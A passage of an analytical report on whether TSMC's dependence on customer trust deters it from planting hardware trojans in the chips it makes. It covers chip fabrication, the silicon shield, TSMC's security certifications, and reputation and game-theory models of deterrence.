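# Does TSMC's dependence on trust deter tampering with the chips it makes?

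## Contract chipmaking, hardware trojans and the silicon shield

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Its customers include Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Nvidia, whose processors do much of the world's AI computing. Most of these customers are fabless, meaning they own no chip factories. A fabless company designs a chip on computers, sends the design to a foundry as a file, and receives the finished chips months later.

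The foundry could alter a chip while making it, and the customer has limited means of finding out. A common response is that TSMC would never do this because it depends on its customers' trust. If tampering were discovered, the argument goes, the company would be ruined and Taiwan would lose some of the protection that may come from making chips the whole world needs. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of how chips are made.

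### From design file to finished chip

Engineers at the fabless designer first describe the chip's behaviour in a hardware description language, a kind of programming language for circuits. They simulate the description and revise it until it meets the specification. Software then converts it into logic gates, and a back-end team, either in-house or at a separate firm, places the gates and routes the wires between them. The foundry is already involved at this stage, because it supplies libraries of ready-made circuit cells suited to its manufacturing process. The result is a layout file, often in the GDSII format, that represents the complete chip as layers of polygons.

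The designer sends this file to the foundry and from then on sees little of what happens to it. The foundry first makes masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer of the design onto silicon. In doing so, it routinely changes the customer's shapes. Its software adjusts their outlines because light blurs fine patterns, and fills empty areas with dummy shapes to keep the chip's surface even.

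In the next step, wafer fabrication, machines project the mask patterns onto a disc of silicon, and other machines etch, deposit or implant material to match. The cycle repeats for each layer, more than 100 of them in some modern chips, until the wafer carries many copies of the same design. The wafer is then cut up and the chips are packaged, which means mounting them on a base that connects them to the outside world. TSMC's 2025 annual report lists mask technology and advanced packaging among the company's services, alongside wafer fabrication. One of TSMC's packaging methods, CoWoS, joins several processor chips with stacks of fast memory, and AI processors depend on it. About 85% of TSMC's revenue comes from making chips and most of the rest from advanced packaging, according to a calculation in heise online's *Chip manufacturing* from early 2026. One company may therefore handle every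 step between an AI processor's layout file and the packaged part.

Testing is the customer's main protection. Equipment feeds signals into the chip and compares its responses with the correct ones. This works well for manufacturing faults, which tend to show up in ordinary operation. But no test programme can run through every state of a processor with billions of transistors, so testing is poor at finding a circuit that stays dormant until a very unlikely sequence of events triggers it.

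A customer cannot check a chip for tampering just by looking at it, because the transistors sit under many layers of wiring and are far too small for an optical microscope. A laboratory can strip a chip down layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout, but this destroys the chip. A clean result also applies only to chips made with the same masks and processing, which the customer did not witness.

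### TSMC's position in the market

Designers accept these terms because chip factories are expensive. In the mid-1970s Xerox built one at its PARC research centre for about $15 million, or some $75 million in 2017 dollars. By 2017 a modern plant cost around $15 billion. Such a plant pays off only if it runs at full capacity, and few designers could fill one alone. The computer scientists Carver Mead and Lynn Conway proposed separating design from manufacture in a 1980 textbook. Morris Chang turned that idea into an industry when he founded TSMC in 1987, with money from the Taiwanese government, the Dutch electronics company Philips and firms owned by several wealthy Taiwanese families. TSMC's *Company Profile* still describes "an exclusive focus on manufacturing its customers' products". In 2025 the company made 12,682 different products for 534 customers.

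No rival is close in size. TSMC held a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, as Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) gives the same ranking. Orders for AI server processors kept TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines full that quarter, wrote 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. (The industry names its process generations in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer and denser generation, though the figure no longer measures any actual part of the chip.)

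That 72.5% covers both old and new processes, so it probably understates TSMC's share of advanced chips. The figures for advanced chips are older and cover Taiwan as a whole. In *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, the political scientist Roger Chifeng Liu cites a 2023 US International Trade Commission estimate that Taiwan made around 92% of the most advanced logic chips, those below 10 nanometres, with TSMC responsible for the overwhelming majority of leading-edge production. TSMC has since been adding plants in the United States and Japan, so Taiwan's share may have fallen even if TSMC's has not.

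Liu also describes TSMC as dominant in AI chips but gives no percentage. Individual products support this description. Nvidia was still making its AI accelerators on an improved version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process in early 2026, and heise online expected AMD to use the 2-nanometre process for its competing line. Advanced chips, made on processes of 7 nanometres and below, accounted for 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* for the Korean site iNews24.

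### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is a hidden, deliberate change to a chip that makes it fail, leak data or give control to someone other than its owner. The name refers to the Greek horse, because the device appears harmless while it secretly carries out malicious operations (Garcia, 2018). A typical trojan has a trigger and a payload. The trigger is a circuit that responds to an event so rare that the trojan gets through testing, such as a sequence of instructions that no normal program would contain. It then activates the payload, which might shut the chip down or give an ordinary program the powers of the operating system. Firmware Security's *A witch-hunt for trojans in our chips* (2018) adds subtler possibilities, such as leaking encryption keys or generating keys so weak that an adversary can recover them.

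Intent separates a trojan from a design flaw. Spectre and Meltdown, two processor vulnerabilities disclosed in 2018, let attackers read data they should not have seen, but they came from honest attempts to make processors faster. Counterfeiting also differs from inserting a trojan, because a vendor can lie about a part without hiding anything inside a working chip. In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office set up a fictitious company and asked for quotes on military-grade parts with made-up part numbers. It received at least 40 offers from vendors in China, who were lying about what they had to sell.

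Several parties could plant a trojan, including a rogue engineer at the company that designs the chip or a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks. In *Supply-Chain Security and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier points out that someone can add a back door to a chip during fabrication even if its design is secure, and academic researchers have built such chips to prove it.

There is, however, no publicly confirmed case of a foundry doing this to a customer. The stories that come closest fall short in different ways:

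- A trojan supposedly disabled a Syrian air-defence radar during an airstrike. Firmware Security presents this as rumour.
- Bloomberg reported in 2018 that China had placed secret microchips on server boards bound for American companies, including Apple and Amazon. The companies denied it, and Garcia, writing a few weeks later, saw no way of knowing who was right. The alleged tampering was in any case with circuit boards, a later stage of production than the foundry's.
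- Rice SIMS's *Malicious Hardware* refers to a University of Cambridge report of trojans in commercial chips, but does not trace them to a foundry.
- The US National Security Agency did subvert Cisco routers meant for the Syrian telephone company. It did so, as Schneier notes, by exploiting the shipping process.

It is hard to know how reassuring this is, because a foundry that had tampered with chips without being detected would have the same public record as one that had never tampered with any.

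### The silicon shield

The silicon shield is the claim that the world's need for Taiwan's chips deters a Chinese attack or brings others to Taiwan's defence. The journalist Craig Addison coined the term, but sources disagree about when. A guest on the podcast episode USIP's *‘Silicon Shield’* said it was in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Liu associates the idea with 2021, while Hsieh (2019) dates Addison's book to 2001 and a documentary of the same name to 2009.

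Addison's own articles settle most of the question of dates. The phrase "silicon shield" was in print by 29 September 2000, when the International Herald Tribune published the opinion piece *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (Addison, 2000). A note at the end described the book as forthcoming. In May 2001, a newspaper article by Addison (2001) announced that the new book was about to go on sale. The phrase therefore dates from 2000 at the latest and the book from 2001, so Liu's date is two decades too late.

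In his 2000 article, Addison argued that China would hesitate to attack Taiwan because wrecking its factories would wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies in the United States, Japan and Europe. He argued that President Jiang Zemin, a former minister of electronics, must have known this. If China attacked anyway, Addison thought the United States would very probably intervene because it depended on Taiwanese hardware. He compared this to the Gulf War, which he thought had more to do with Kuwait's oil than with its freedom.

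Addison's silicon shield included a wider range of goods than today's. Taiwan was then the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, and Addison named the computer makers Acer and Quanta alongside TSMC. As TSMC pulled ahead of its competitors, the argument narrowed to advanced chips. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, made a version of it on CNN in 2022, saying that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable" and cause economic turmoil on both sides. Taipei Times (2022) quoted his remarks with approval, but an opinion piece in Taipei Times (2025) called the shield a myth.

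Addison was writing about interruptions to supply, not about whether customers could trust the chips. Applying his argument to tampering requires a further premise, that other countries will protect a source of chips only as long as they want the chips. If buyers came to suspect that Taiwanese chips carried trojans, they would have a reason to pay for factories elsewhere, and Taiwan's safety would matter a little less to them. On this view, the dependence that should restrain Beijing also gives Taiwan a reason to keep its chips free of trojans.

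### The argument in five premises

Charles Thacker, a computer scientist who had worked at Xerox PARC, made the commercial part of the case for deterrence in *A gloomy look at the integrity of hardware* (2017). His commentary, published in Communications of the ACM, discussed a paper about a trojan that a malicious foundry could add to a chip. Thacker asked whether the threat was realistic and answered in one sentence that "no foundry wants to compromise its business model by being identified as untrustworthy". He then moved on to possible remedies.

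That brevity is fairly typical, and people more often assume the argument than work it out. Milos Prvulovic, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, says in Communications of the ACM's *Are Computer Chips the New Security Threat?* that most people, even security researchers, "have not questioned the integrity of hardware". Researchers who do question it tend to assume the foundry is malicious and ask what it could do, without considering its motives. Writers on the silicon shield have other concerns. Liu, for example, ties Taiwan's standing as a trusted supplier to its political alignment and its compliance with US export controls, but a foundry could satisfy Washington on both and still ship altered chips.

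Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Trust is what TSMC sells.
2. Tampering would probably be exposed, in the sense that the public would learn of it on evidence convincing enough for customers to act.
3. Exposure would be ruinous for TSMC.
4. Taiwan shares the loss.
5. Whoever might tamper bears that loss.

The claim about trust has some support. TSMC's own statement that it "has gained customer trust from around the world" is weak evidence, since a company would be expected to say this, but Liu also names accumulated customer trust as a reason Taiwan's foundries are hard to replace. Liu's other reasons are the capital a competitor would need and know-how that nobody has written down. A customer who stays with TSMC because nobody else can make the chip might therefore stay even after losing trust in it. TSMC's enormous market share gives it a great deal to lose, but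 also leaves its customers with few alternatives, so it is not obvious that being caught tampering would ruin it.

The important word in Thacker's sentence is "identified", because a foundry could fear exposure and still tamper if it thought exposure unlikely. Thacker doubted that technical checks would catch the kind of trojan under discussion, and suggested an independent monitor inside the foundry's operations instead.

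The premise about Taiwan extends the argument to people who may care little about TSMC's profits. A Taiwanese official tempted to use the foundry for espionage would have to weigh the possible gains against the risk to the island's security. That risk would deter the official much less if the silicon shield is weak to begin with.

Even if the rest of the argument holds, dependence on trust deters only those who would suffer if the tampering were exposed. TSMC's managers clearly would. A bribed technician risks a job and perhaps a prison sentence, which is serious but a much smaller stake than the company's survival. A foreign intelligence service might lose very little, and if its government wanted TSMC weakened, the scandal could even be a further benefit. TSMC might suffer the full damage from a trojan that its managers had known nothing about.

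## What TSMC promises its customers and how it keeps the promise

Customers may trust TSMC not to compete with them, not to leak their designs, or not to alter their chips. The deterrence argument depends on the last of these. But TSMC's reputation grew out of its promise not to compete, and most of the security measures it describes publicly are meant to prevent leaks.

### The promise not to compete

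Before TSMC, a chip designer without a factory usually had to buy spare capacity from a company that sold its own chips, and so had to show a possible competitor how its product worked. According to TSMC's 2025 annual report, customer trust is based on the commitment it made when it opened in 1987 never to compete with its customers, and it has never designed, made or marketed a chip under its own name. Under this neutral-supplier model, AMD and Nvidia can both send TSMC their designs without giving them to a rival.

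Lu reports in *TSMC leader highlighted "trust" as a key success ingredient* that C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, spoke to customers at the company's technology symposium in May 2023. Wei told them that Intel and Samsung could thrive without contract orders, whereas TSMC has no products of its own. He then asked, "Will you give your product designs to companies that are also capable of designing?"

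That question is about copying. A company with its own chip designers could use what it learned from a customer, which TSMC could not do without becoming a different sort of company. Wei's remark about contract orders better supports the deterrence argument. Samsung could lose every foundry customer and still sell memory chips and phones, but TSMC would have almost nothing left to sell. TSMC therefore has more reason than Samsung to avoid anything that would drive customers away, including tampering. However, Wei was making a sales pitch, and some designers evidently accept the risk, since Samsung is the second-largest foundry.

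TSMC also depends on some customers much more than others. It served 534 customers with 305 process technologies in 2025, but customers with headquarters in North America brought in 75% of its revenue. China accounted for 9%, the rest of the Asia-Pacific region excluding Japan for another 9%, Japan for 4%, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa for 3%. High-performance computing, which includes AI processors, brought in 58% of revenue, and smartphones brought in 29%.

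Two customers paid about NT$1.37 trillion of TSMC's NT$3.81 trillion in revenue in 2025. TSMC does not name them, but it has to disclose any customer that brings in at least a tenth of its revenue. Customer A's share rose from 12% in 2024 to 19% in 2025, while customer B's fell from 22% to 17%. If either lost faith in TSMC's chips, it would hurt the company far more than losing a few hundred small customers. Either could also presumably insist on inspections that a small designer would never get.

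TSMC's 1987 promise not to compete with its customers is narrower than the word "neutral" might suggest, because it does not commit the company to treating them all equally. In 2025 TSMC held quarterly review meetings with only 30 of them, according to its sustainability report for that year. The company also acknowledges that capacity for advanced processes is short, so it has to decide whose orders come first. US export rules also require it to screen some customers and turn others away.

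Some of TSMC's customers are also its business partners. Bosch, Infineon and NXP are building a plant in Dresden with TSMC through a joint venture, the Taipei Times reported in May 2025. This does not break the promise, because the plant will be a foundry like TSMC's others. But a competitor of Infineon that had its chips made there would depend on TSMC to keep the design from Infineon, which owns part of the plant.

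### Keeping customers' designs apart

The same problem exists, less visibly, at every TSMC plant. As a neutral supplier, TSMC holds the designs of fierce competitors, so a single dishonest employee could do more harm there than at a firm that made only its own chips. The standard reassurance is that TSMC keeps the designs apart. Nenni (2025), in *Why TSMC is Known as the Trusted Foundry*, credits it with "a strict firewall between customer designs" and a record of handling confidential data without leaks. Nenni offers no evidence for either claim, and the article appears on the trade site SemiWiki, on a page with a TSMC banner.

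TSMC's own documents set out a policy that only authorised staff can open each customer's engineering and production data. Under this need-to-know principle, an engineer who prepares masks for one customer should have no way to browse another's files. TSMC divides its factory-floor controls into logical, physical and authorisation controls, which roughly cover what people can do on the computers, where they can go, and who grants permission.

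The main safeguards, drawn from the sustainability report and TSMC's investor page *Information Security*, appear below with the outsiders who check them: customers, auditors for the security-management standard ISO 27001, and evaluators who inspect individual plants under the Common Criteria standard.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to stop | Who checks it besides TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know access to customers' data | Employees reading or passing on designs they do not work on | ISO 27001 auditors, plant evaluators, some customers |
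| Intrusion detection, data-loss prevention, confidentiality labels on documents and email | Hackers getting in and files getting out | ISO 27001 auditors, some customers |
| Guards, entry controls and cameras | Trespass and the theft of wafers, masks or documents | Plant evaluators, at certified plants |
| Controlled storage, shipping and destruction of scrap | Rejected or surplus chips leaving the plant | Plant evaluators, at certified plants |
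| Virus scans of new machines and security rules for suppliers | Malicious software arriving on factory equipment, and leaks through suppliers | An outside rating platform and an equipment certification scheme |
| Staff training and discipline | Careless or dishonest handling of secrets | ISO 27001 auditors, for the procedures; the results rest on TSMC's word |

TSMC has more than 800 cameras with AI image recognition across its plants and offices, and they issue over 80,000 warnings a month. In 2025 the company involved over 1,000 employees in information security and hired more than 1,800 outside security staff. It put its spending at more than NT$1 billion, only about 0.03% of revenue, though the figure may leave out salaries.

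Other measures are routine. Between the start of 2025 and February 2026, TSMC closed around 3,100 customer accounts on its online portal because nobody had used them for over a year. Such an account is useful to a thief because its owner may have changed jobs and will not notice a strange login.

Logging deserves more attention than TSMC gives it in public. A log records who opened, copied or changed a file, and after an incident it may be the only way to find the person responsible. Data-loss prevention cannot work without some logging, but TSMC's list of its main security measures for 2025 does not describe how it logs access to customers' designs. For tampering, the most important details are whether the logs record changes as well as copying, how long TSMC keeps them, and whether anyone who can edit a design can also edit the log.

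TSMC disciplined 0.064% of its 90,557 employees in 2025, or nearly 60 people, for breaking its rules on information security or proprietary information. The number is small, but it is hard to interpret because it includes only the people TSMC caught. The company also reported no major security incident that leaked customers' information that year. That report does not cover TSMC's own manufacturing secrets, which employees have been prosecuted for stealing in cases discussed later.

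### What outsiders check

Customers have the strongest motive to check TSMC's information security closely, since a leak would hurt them. Eight of them completed audits of it in 2025, and another 20 assessed it by questionnaire. Those 28 were about 5% of TSMC's customers, although they may well have included the largest. In 2023, six customers completed audits and 21 used questionnaires. A questionnaire is a weak check because the customer learns only what TSMC chooses to answer.

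TSMC reports that the 2025 reviews found no material deficiencies, but this is its own summary of other companies' findings. The one endorsement it has published by name is from Werner Gutau, a head of security at the chipmaker Infineon, who vouched for TSMC's "secure chip manufacturing environment and process". Infineon makes chips for which security matters a great deal, so its opinion has some value, but it is also TSMC's partner in Dresden, and the quotation comes from TSMC's website.

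TSMC has held an ISO 27001 certificate since 2008. Auditors with no stake in the designs carry out a full audit every three years and a shorter visit every year. The certificate covers some of the steps a saboteur would want access to. One is mask data preparation, in which the foundry turns the customer's layout into instructions for making masks. Another is "IP merge", in which the foundry replaces placeholders in the layout with complete circuit blocks licensed from other companies. Both steps involve legitimate changes to the customer's file, so a saboteur could disguise an illegitimate change as part of the same work.

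However, the standard concerns how a company manages security. Auditors check whether it has identified its risks, written rules to deal with them and followed those rules. They do not compare masks with customers' designs. The only wafer production the certificate names is in Tainan, in southern Taiwan.

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) are more demanding. Governments and companies use them to evaluate the security of products, at assurance levels from EAL1 to EAL7. TSMC became interested in them because of chips for passports, identity cards and electronic payments, which often cannot be sold without a certificate. TSMC explains that the certificate can apply to a product or to a manufacturing site. If the site is certified, the designer of a passport chip does not need to have the factory evaluated again for every new product.

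Six TSMC plants had certificates at EAL6 by June 2021, and ten had site certificates at that level by February 2024. The sustainability report lists eight plants that received site certificates from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) in 2025. They include two parts of Fab 18, where TSMC makes 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre chips, and five advanced packaging plants, so the scheme covers much more than old processes. But the list includes no plant outside Taiwan and neither of the Hsinchu and Kaohsiung sites where TSMC is expanding 2-nanometre production. TSMC may well add the newer plants, as it obtained certificates for Fab 18 soon after opening it.

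"EAL6" sounds like a verdict of six out of seven on the security of everything the plant makes. For a site it means something more limited, as certificates for two of TSMC's competitors show. BSI's *GlobalFoundries Fab 1 Dresden* (2026) and the certificate that BSI (2025) issued to UMC, another Taiwanese foundry, list the same six requirements, and all of them concern the way a product is developed and made. In plain terms, evaluators ask whether the site:

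- controls changes to files and materials, and keeps track of old versions
- applies that control to everything that needs it
- protects the work from intruders and from its own staff
- delivers the product securely
- follows a defined process from start to finish
- uses well-defined tools.

An EAL6 evaluation of a chip would also include a close study of its design and attempts to break it, which a site evaluation does not. TSMC's site certificates should have the same scope as its competitors', because the Common Criteria specify which of these requirements belong to EAL6.

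Even so, this is the outside check most relevant to tampering. The Common Criteria require a site to protect the integrity of a design as well as its confidentiality, and change control is meant to prevent unauthorised modifications. If a plant works as its certificate implies, a technician should find it hard to swap a mask file unnoticed. The evaluators are also independent of the foundry. UMC's came from the German testing company TÜV Informationstechnik, and the BSI issued the certificate.

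There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on these certificates. First, TSMC obtained them to make security chips. An AI processor may pass through the same building, but TSMC does not claim to handle every order under the procedures it uses for a passport chip.

The second is that a certificate gives little information about whom the management would obey. Hua Hong Semiconductor (2025), a Chinese foundry, prepared two of its plants in Wuxi for evaluation at the same EAL6 level, with France's cybersecurity agency as the certification body. If both passed, a Western army would have good reason to believe that the plants controlled their staff and visitors, but hardly any new reason to believe that their managers would refuse an order from Beijing. The same limit applies to TSMC, whichever government might give the order.

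### From keeping secrets to leaving chips alone

TSMC has kept its promise not to compete with its customers for almost 40 years, and anyone can confirm this, because competing would mean putting a product on sale. Leaks are harder to detect, but they sometimes surface, for instance when a rival's chip looks suspiciously similar or a former employee ends up in court. A dormant trojan might never be detected. TSMC's good record is therefore weaker evidence about leaks than about competition, and weaker still about altered chips.

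TSMC has presumably had chances to make money from chips of its own, and has passed them up to keep its customers comfortable. A company that takes such a long view is less likely to cheat its customers for a quick profit. The neutral-supplier model also removes one motive for tampering, since TSMC has no competing processor that would sell better if Nvidia's broke down. But the most worrying reasons for planting a trojan in an AI chip, espionage and sabotage, have nothing to do with market share. TSMC's resistance to commercial temptation is weaker evidence about how it would respond to pressure from a government, or whether it would notice a spy.

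The safeguards against leaks also give some protection against tampering. To add a useful circuit to a modern processor, a saboteur would normally need to see the layout, find room in it and work out which wires to tap. Need-to-know access makes this impossible for most of TSMC's 90,000 employees. It does not stop the few who work on that customer's data, some of whom must be able to change the file because their job includes adjusting the customer's shapes. Protection against them depends on whether a second person, or a program they cannot influence, compares the file before and after their changes.

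Data-loss prevention is even less relevant. It monitors for information leaving the company without permission, but a saboteur who already has the layout does not need to send any out, and the altered chip ships in the customer's own order.

Controls that managers run also do little to restrain the managers. TSMC's chief information security officer, Cliff Hou, is a senior vice president and one of its top operations executives. The security organisation reports every six months to a board committee under an independent director, Sir Peter Bonfield. The committee could reasonably learn from these reports that security was underfunded, but it would be unlikely to learn that senior staff had agreed to alter one product out of more than 12,000.

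Secrecy can even hinder checks for tampering. A customer that followed its own wafers through the plant, from mask-making to packaging, would see much of its competitors' work, so TSMC has a legitimate reason to refuse. An independent monitor of the kind Thacker suggested could avoid this problem by watching everyone's wafers on behalf of all the customers. Common Criteria evaluators currently come closest to that role, but they assess procedures rather than watch wafers, and they do so at long intervals. UMC's certificate, for example, is valid for a little over two years.

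## When fear of exposure outweighs the gain from tampering

TSMC's managers run its controls themselves, so apart from conscience and the law, the fear of losing more from a discovered trojan than they could gain by planting one should keep them honest. In the early 1980s, economists worked out when such fear is enough to keep an ordinary seller honest. Their answer applies fairly well to a foundry, but it needs extra terms to account for a foreign government, which may not care much if the foundry collapses.

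### What a dishonest seller gives up

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would make a seller keep its promises if no court could enforce them. In their model, buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, so a seller can promise a good product, deliver a cheap one and keep the difference. It can do this only once, because buyers tell one another, and by the next round of purchases none will trust that seller again. Klein and Leffler also assumed that managers care only about maximising wealth and not about honesty itself.

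Under perfect competition, a seller will cheat even if every buyer would hear about it. The price just covers the cost of production, so an honest seller's future sales earn no more than it could make in another business, and losing them is no punishment. Buyers realise this and refuse to pay for quality they do not expect to get. Honest trade in good products therefore requires a price well above cost, which gives the seller a stream of extra profit that it would lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler liken this extra to "protection money" that customers pay.

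How much future profit it takes to keep a seller honest depends on the discount rate, the annual rate at which people mark down money they will receive later. At a rate of 10%, a profit of $1 a year forever is worth $10 today. A seller that would lose all future profit by cheating therefore stays honest as long as the one-off gain is less than ten times the yearly profit from honesty. At 5%, the limit rises to 20 times. A more impatient seller has a higher discount rate, so its customers can rely less on its fear of losing them.

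TSMC has large profits to protect. It reported a net profit of 45.1% of revenue for 2025. Much of that probably comes from its technical lead and the AI boom, and little from customers deliberately paying for trust, but TSMC has the same incentive to avoid losing profits whatever their source.

TSMC's factories add to its incentive not to tamper. Klein and Leffler treat sunk investment, money a company could not get back by selling its assets, as a form of collateral. Even a machine with other uses costs its owner interest until it is sold. Few companies could take over an advanced chip plant and run it, so TSMC would struggle to recover its investment if customers left.

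A wide product range also helps deter tampering if customers respond to one bad product by avoiding everything the company makes, because tampering with any one product then puts the profits on the whole range at risk. A trojan in a single obscure TSMC chip could threaten the profits on thousands of other products if other customers took it as a warning about their own chips. If they thought it didn't affect them, TSMC would risk only one customer's orders.

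Buyers must also know whom to blame. Klein and Leffler point out that if buyers cannot tell which firm supplied a bad product, the cheat shares the damage with the whole industry. A chip buyer usually knows which foundry made the chip, but not whether the foundry, the design team or a supplier of circuit blocks planted a trojan in it.

### Slow or unlikely discovery

Klein and Leffler's model assumes that discovery is quick and certain. These are its least realistic assumptions when the product is a chip with a dormant trojan. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, relaxed both. The central result of both this paper and the published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983), is that sellers of good products must earn a premium, or they will profit by cutting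 quality until buyers notice. In the working paper, Shapiro calls this "milking" a reputation.

Suppose a good product costs $100 to make and the worst version anyone could sell costs $80. A seller who switched to the worst version would save $20 once. To deter the switch, the premium on the good product must equal the discount rate times that saving. At a discount rate of 10%, the premium is $2, so the good product has to sell for $102.

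When buyers might not notice bad quality, Shapiro divides the discount rate by the chance that they will. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, a 10% rate becomes 100%, and the price has to rise to $120. As a deterrent, the seller's future profits are now worth one year's earnings instead of ten, which is the same as multiplying the loss by the probability of getting caught.

The deterrent is also weaker when exposure would come later. At a 10% discount rate, a loss ten years from now counts only 39% as much as the same loss today. A trojan that stays dormant for years could weaken the deterrent in both ways, because it may never be discovered and, if it is, the people responsible may have left by then.

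Shapiro also found that a minimum quality standard reduces the premium, because a seller gains less from cheating if the worst permitted product is fairly good. Customers' tests have a similar effect for chips. They may not catch every trojan, but they can rule out crude ones, and a saboteur may gain less from a trojan that has to be small and rarely active.

### The condition for a foundry and for a state

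For a foundry, the result comes down to three quantities:

- G is the gain from tampering.
- p is the chance of exposure.
- L is the value today of the profits the foundry would lose after exposure.

A foundry whose managers care only about its profits tampers only if G is greater than p × L.

In the economists' models, a dishonest seller gains by saving money on a worse product, but adding a trojan takes extra work. The foundry's gain, G, must therefore come from someone who wants the trojan, as a payment, a favour or relief from a threat. The condition also treats G as something the foundry keeps even if the trojan is discovered. If early discovery would eliminate the gain, the foundry would need a somewhat larger offer to tamper.

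An outside state has a different calculation, because TSMC's lost profits are mostly not its own. It tampers only if its gain is greater than p × (sL + qR), where:

- s is the share of the foundry's loss that the state feels.
- q is the chance that investigators identify the state once the trojan is public.
- R is the cost to the state of whatever retaliation follows.

A state might bear part of L because its own companies depend on TSMC's chips, or because it collects taxes from TSMC. The value of s could be above 1 for a government that relied on TSMC for its country's safety, and it is negative for a rival that would profit from TSMC's ruin. The values for particular states and the evidence on p, q and L come later.

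### A worked example

TSMC's net income in 2025 was US$55.21 billion. The other numbers in this example are invented to show how the condition behaves. Suppose exposure would permanently cost TSMC half of that income, about $27.6 billion a year. With a discount rate of 10%, L is about $276 billion. Suppose also that a state behind the tampering has a 50% chance of being identified after exposure, and that retaliation would then cost it $20 billion. Then q × R is $10 billion.

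The table shows how much each party would need to gain, in billions of dollars, for tampering to be worthwhile. In the main case, the chance of exposure is 10%.

| Who decides | Loss if exposed | Gain needed if p = 1% | Gain needed if p = 10% | Gain needed if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's managers, acting for the company | 276 | 2.8 | 27.6 | 138 |
| State that feels half of TSMC's loss (s = 0.5) | 148 | 1.5 | 14.8 | 74 |
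| State that feels a twentieth of it (s = 0.05) | 23.8 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 11.9 |
| State that profits from it (s = −0.05) | −3.8 | −0.04 | −0.38 | −1.9 |

If tampering had a 10% chance of being exposed, someone would have to offer TSMC half a year's profit to make it worthwhile. It is hard to think of a private client who would offer that much. A state with a small stake in the company would need a gain less than a tenth as large, and a major power could plausibly pay $2.4 billion for access to an adversary's computers.

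The figure for the hostile state is negative because it benefits from the scandal, so it would tamper even if the trojan were useless, as long as the operation cost less than about $380 million. Better detection strengthens such a state's incentive to tamper, because it makes the scandal more likely. In this example, a state is in this position if it would gain more than about 3.6% of what TSMC would lose. Deterring the hostile state requires raising the chance of identifying the culprit from 50% to above 69%, or raising the retaliation above $27.6 billion.

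In the example, a state's threshold also depends on whether it works through TSMC's managers or without their knowledge. To buy the managers' cooperation, the state with the small stake would have to cover the company's expected loss as well as its own, about $30 billion in total. If it could recruit someone else inside the company instead, its threshold would stay close to $2.4 billion. Threats could also cost much less than payment, since a state spends little on a threat that works.

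The recruit makes a separate calculation. Klein and Leffler discuss a similar problem with independent shops, which can spoil a product whose brand they don't own. Their example is Coors, whose unpasteurised beer had to stay cold. The brewery appears to have protected its dealers' profit margins so that they would have something to lose if they didn't keep the beer refrigerated.

A TSMC technician is in much the same position as those dealers. Suppose the job pays $50,000 a year more than the technician could earn elsewhere and would last another 20 years. At a 10% discount rate, that extra pay is worth about $426,000 today. If the technician has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the fear of losing the job is enough to deter them only from taking bribes below about $43,000. The prospect of prison raises that figure, perhaps by a lot, but almost certainly not to billions of dollars.

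The result for the company depends heavily on L. If customers forgave TSMC after three years, L would be $69 billion, and at a 10% chance of exposure its managers' threshold would fall to $6.9 billion. If the lost profits would otherwise have grown by 5% a year, L would double to $552 billion. Net income slightly overstates the loss, because TSMC could sell some of its assets and invest the money elsewhere.

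Deterrence depends on the saboteur's estimate of the chance of exposure. A saboteur who puts p at 1% will act on the 1% column of the table, even if the true chance is 50%. A customer with good detection methods therefore deters more tampering if potential saboteurs know about them.

### Game models of trojan testing

Engineers have modelled the problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. According to *The Seeker's Dilemma* (Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues, 2024), Charles Kamhoua and colleagues were the first to treat trojan testing this way. Their game sets a malicious manufacturer or designer against a tester who lacks the resources to look for every kind of trojan. It is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. According to Kamhoua's Air Force Research Laboratory report, *Survivability Through Optimizing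 Resilient Mechanisms (STORM)* (2017), the result was that fines can deter both rational and irrational attackers if the tester looks for enough classes of trojan.

Saad, Sanjab and colleagues (2017) extended this model in *Hardware Trojan Detection Game* and worked through an example. The manufacturer picks one of four trojans, which would do 1, 2, 4 or 12 units of damage. The buyer tests for two of the four. If the manufacturer's trojan is one of those two, the buyer always finds it and collects a fine. Otherwise, the buyer suffers the damage. The fine represents legal penalties, the lost contract and the harm to the manufacturer's reputation, so it corresponds to L.

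The manufacturer and the buyer both do best by choosing at random, with carefully set odds. With a fine of 8, the manufacturer uses the most damaging trojan 16% of the time and the least damaging one 32% of the time, because the buyer tests hardest for the most damaging one. The two sides break even, on average, at a fine of about 3.

That fine is low relative to a trojan worth 12 because the tests in the example are unrealistically good. They cover half of all possible trojans and always detect those they cover. If a trojan worth 12 had only a 10% chance of discovery, the fine would have to be 108 to stop the manufacturer from profiting on average.

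Saad and colleagues also replaced the assumption that people judge probabilities correctly with prospect theory, in which people exaggerate small probabilities and play down large ones. When both players made these errors, the buyer concentrated too much on the worst trojans, and the manufacturer did better with milder ones. With a fine of 8, the buyer's average gain fell 30%, from 2.19 to 1.54. The break-even fine rose from about 3 to about 4.

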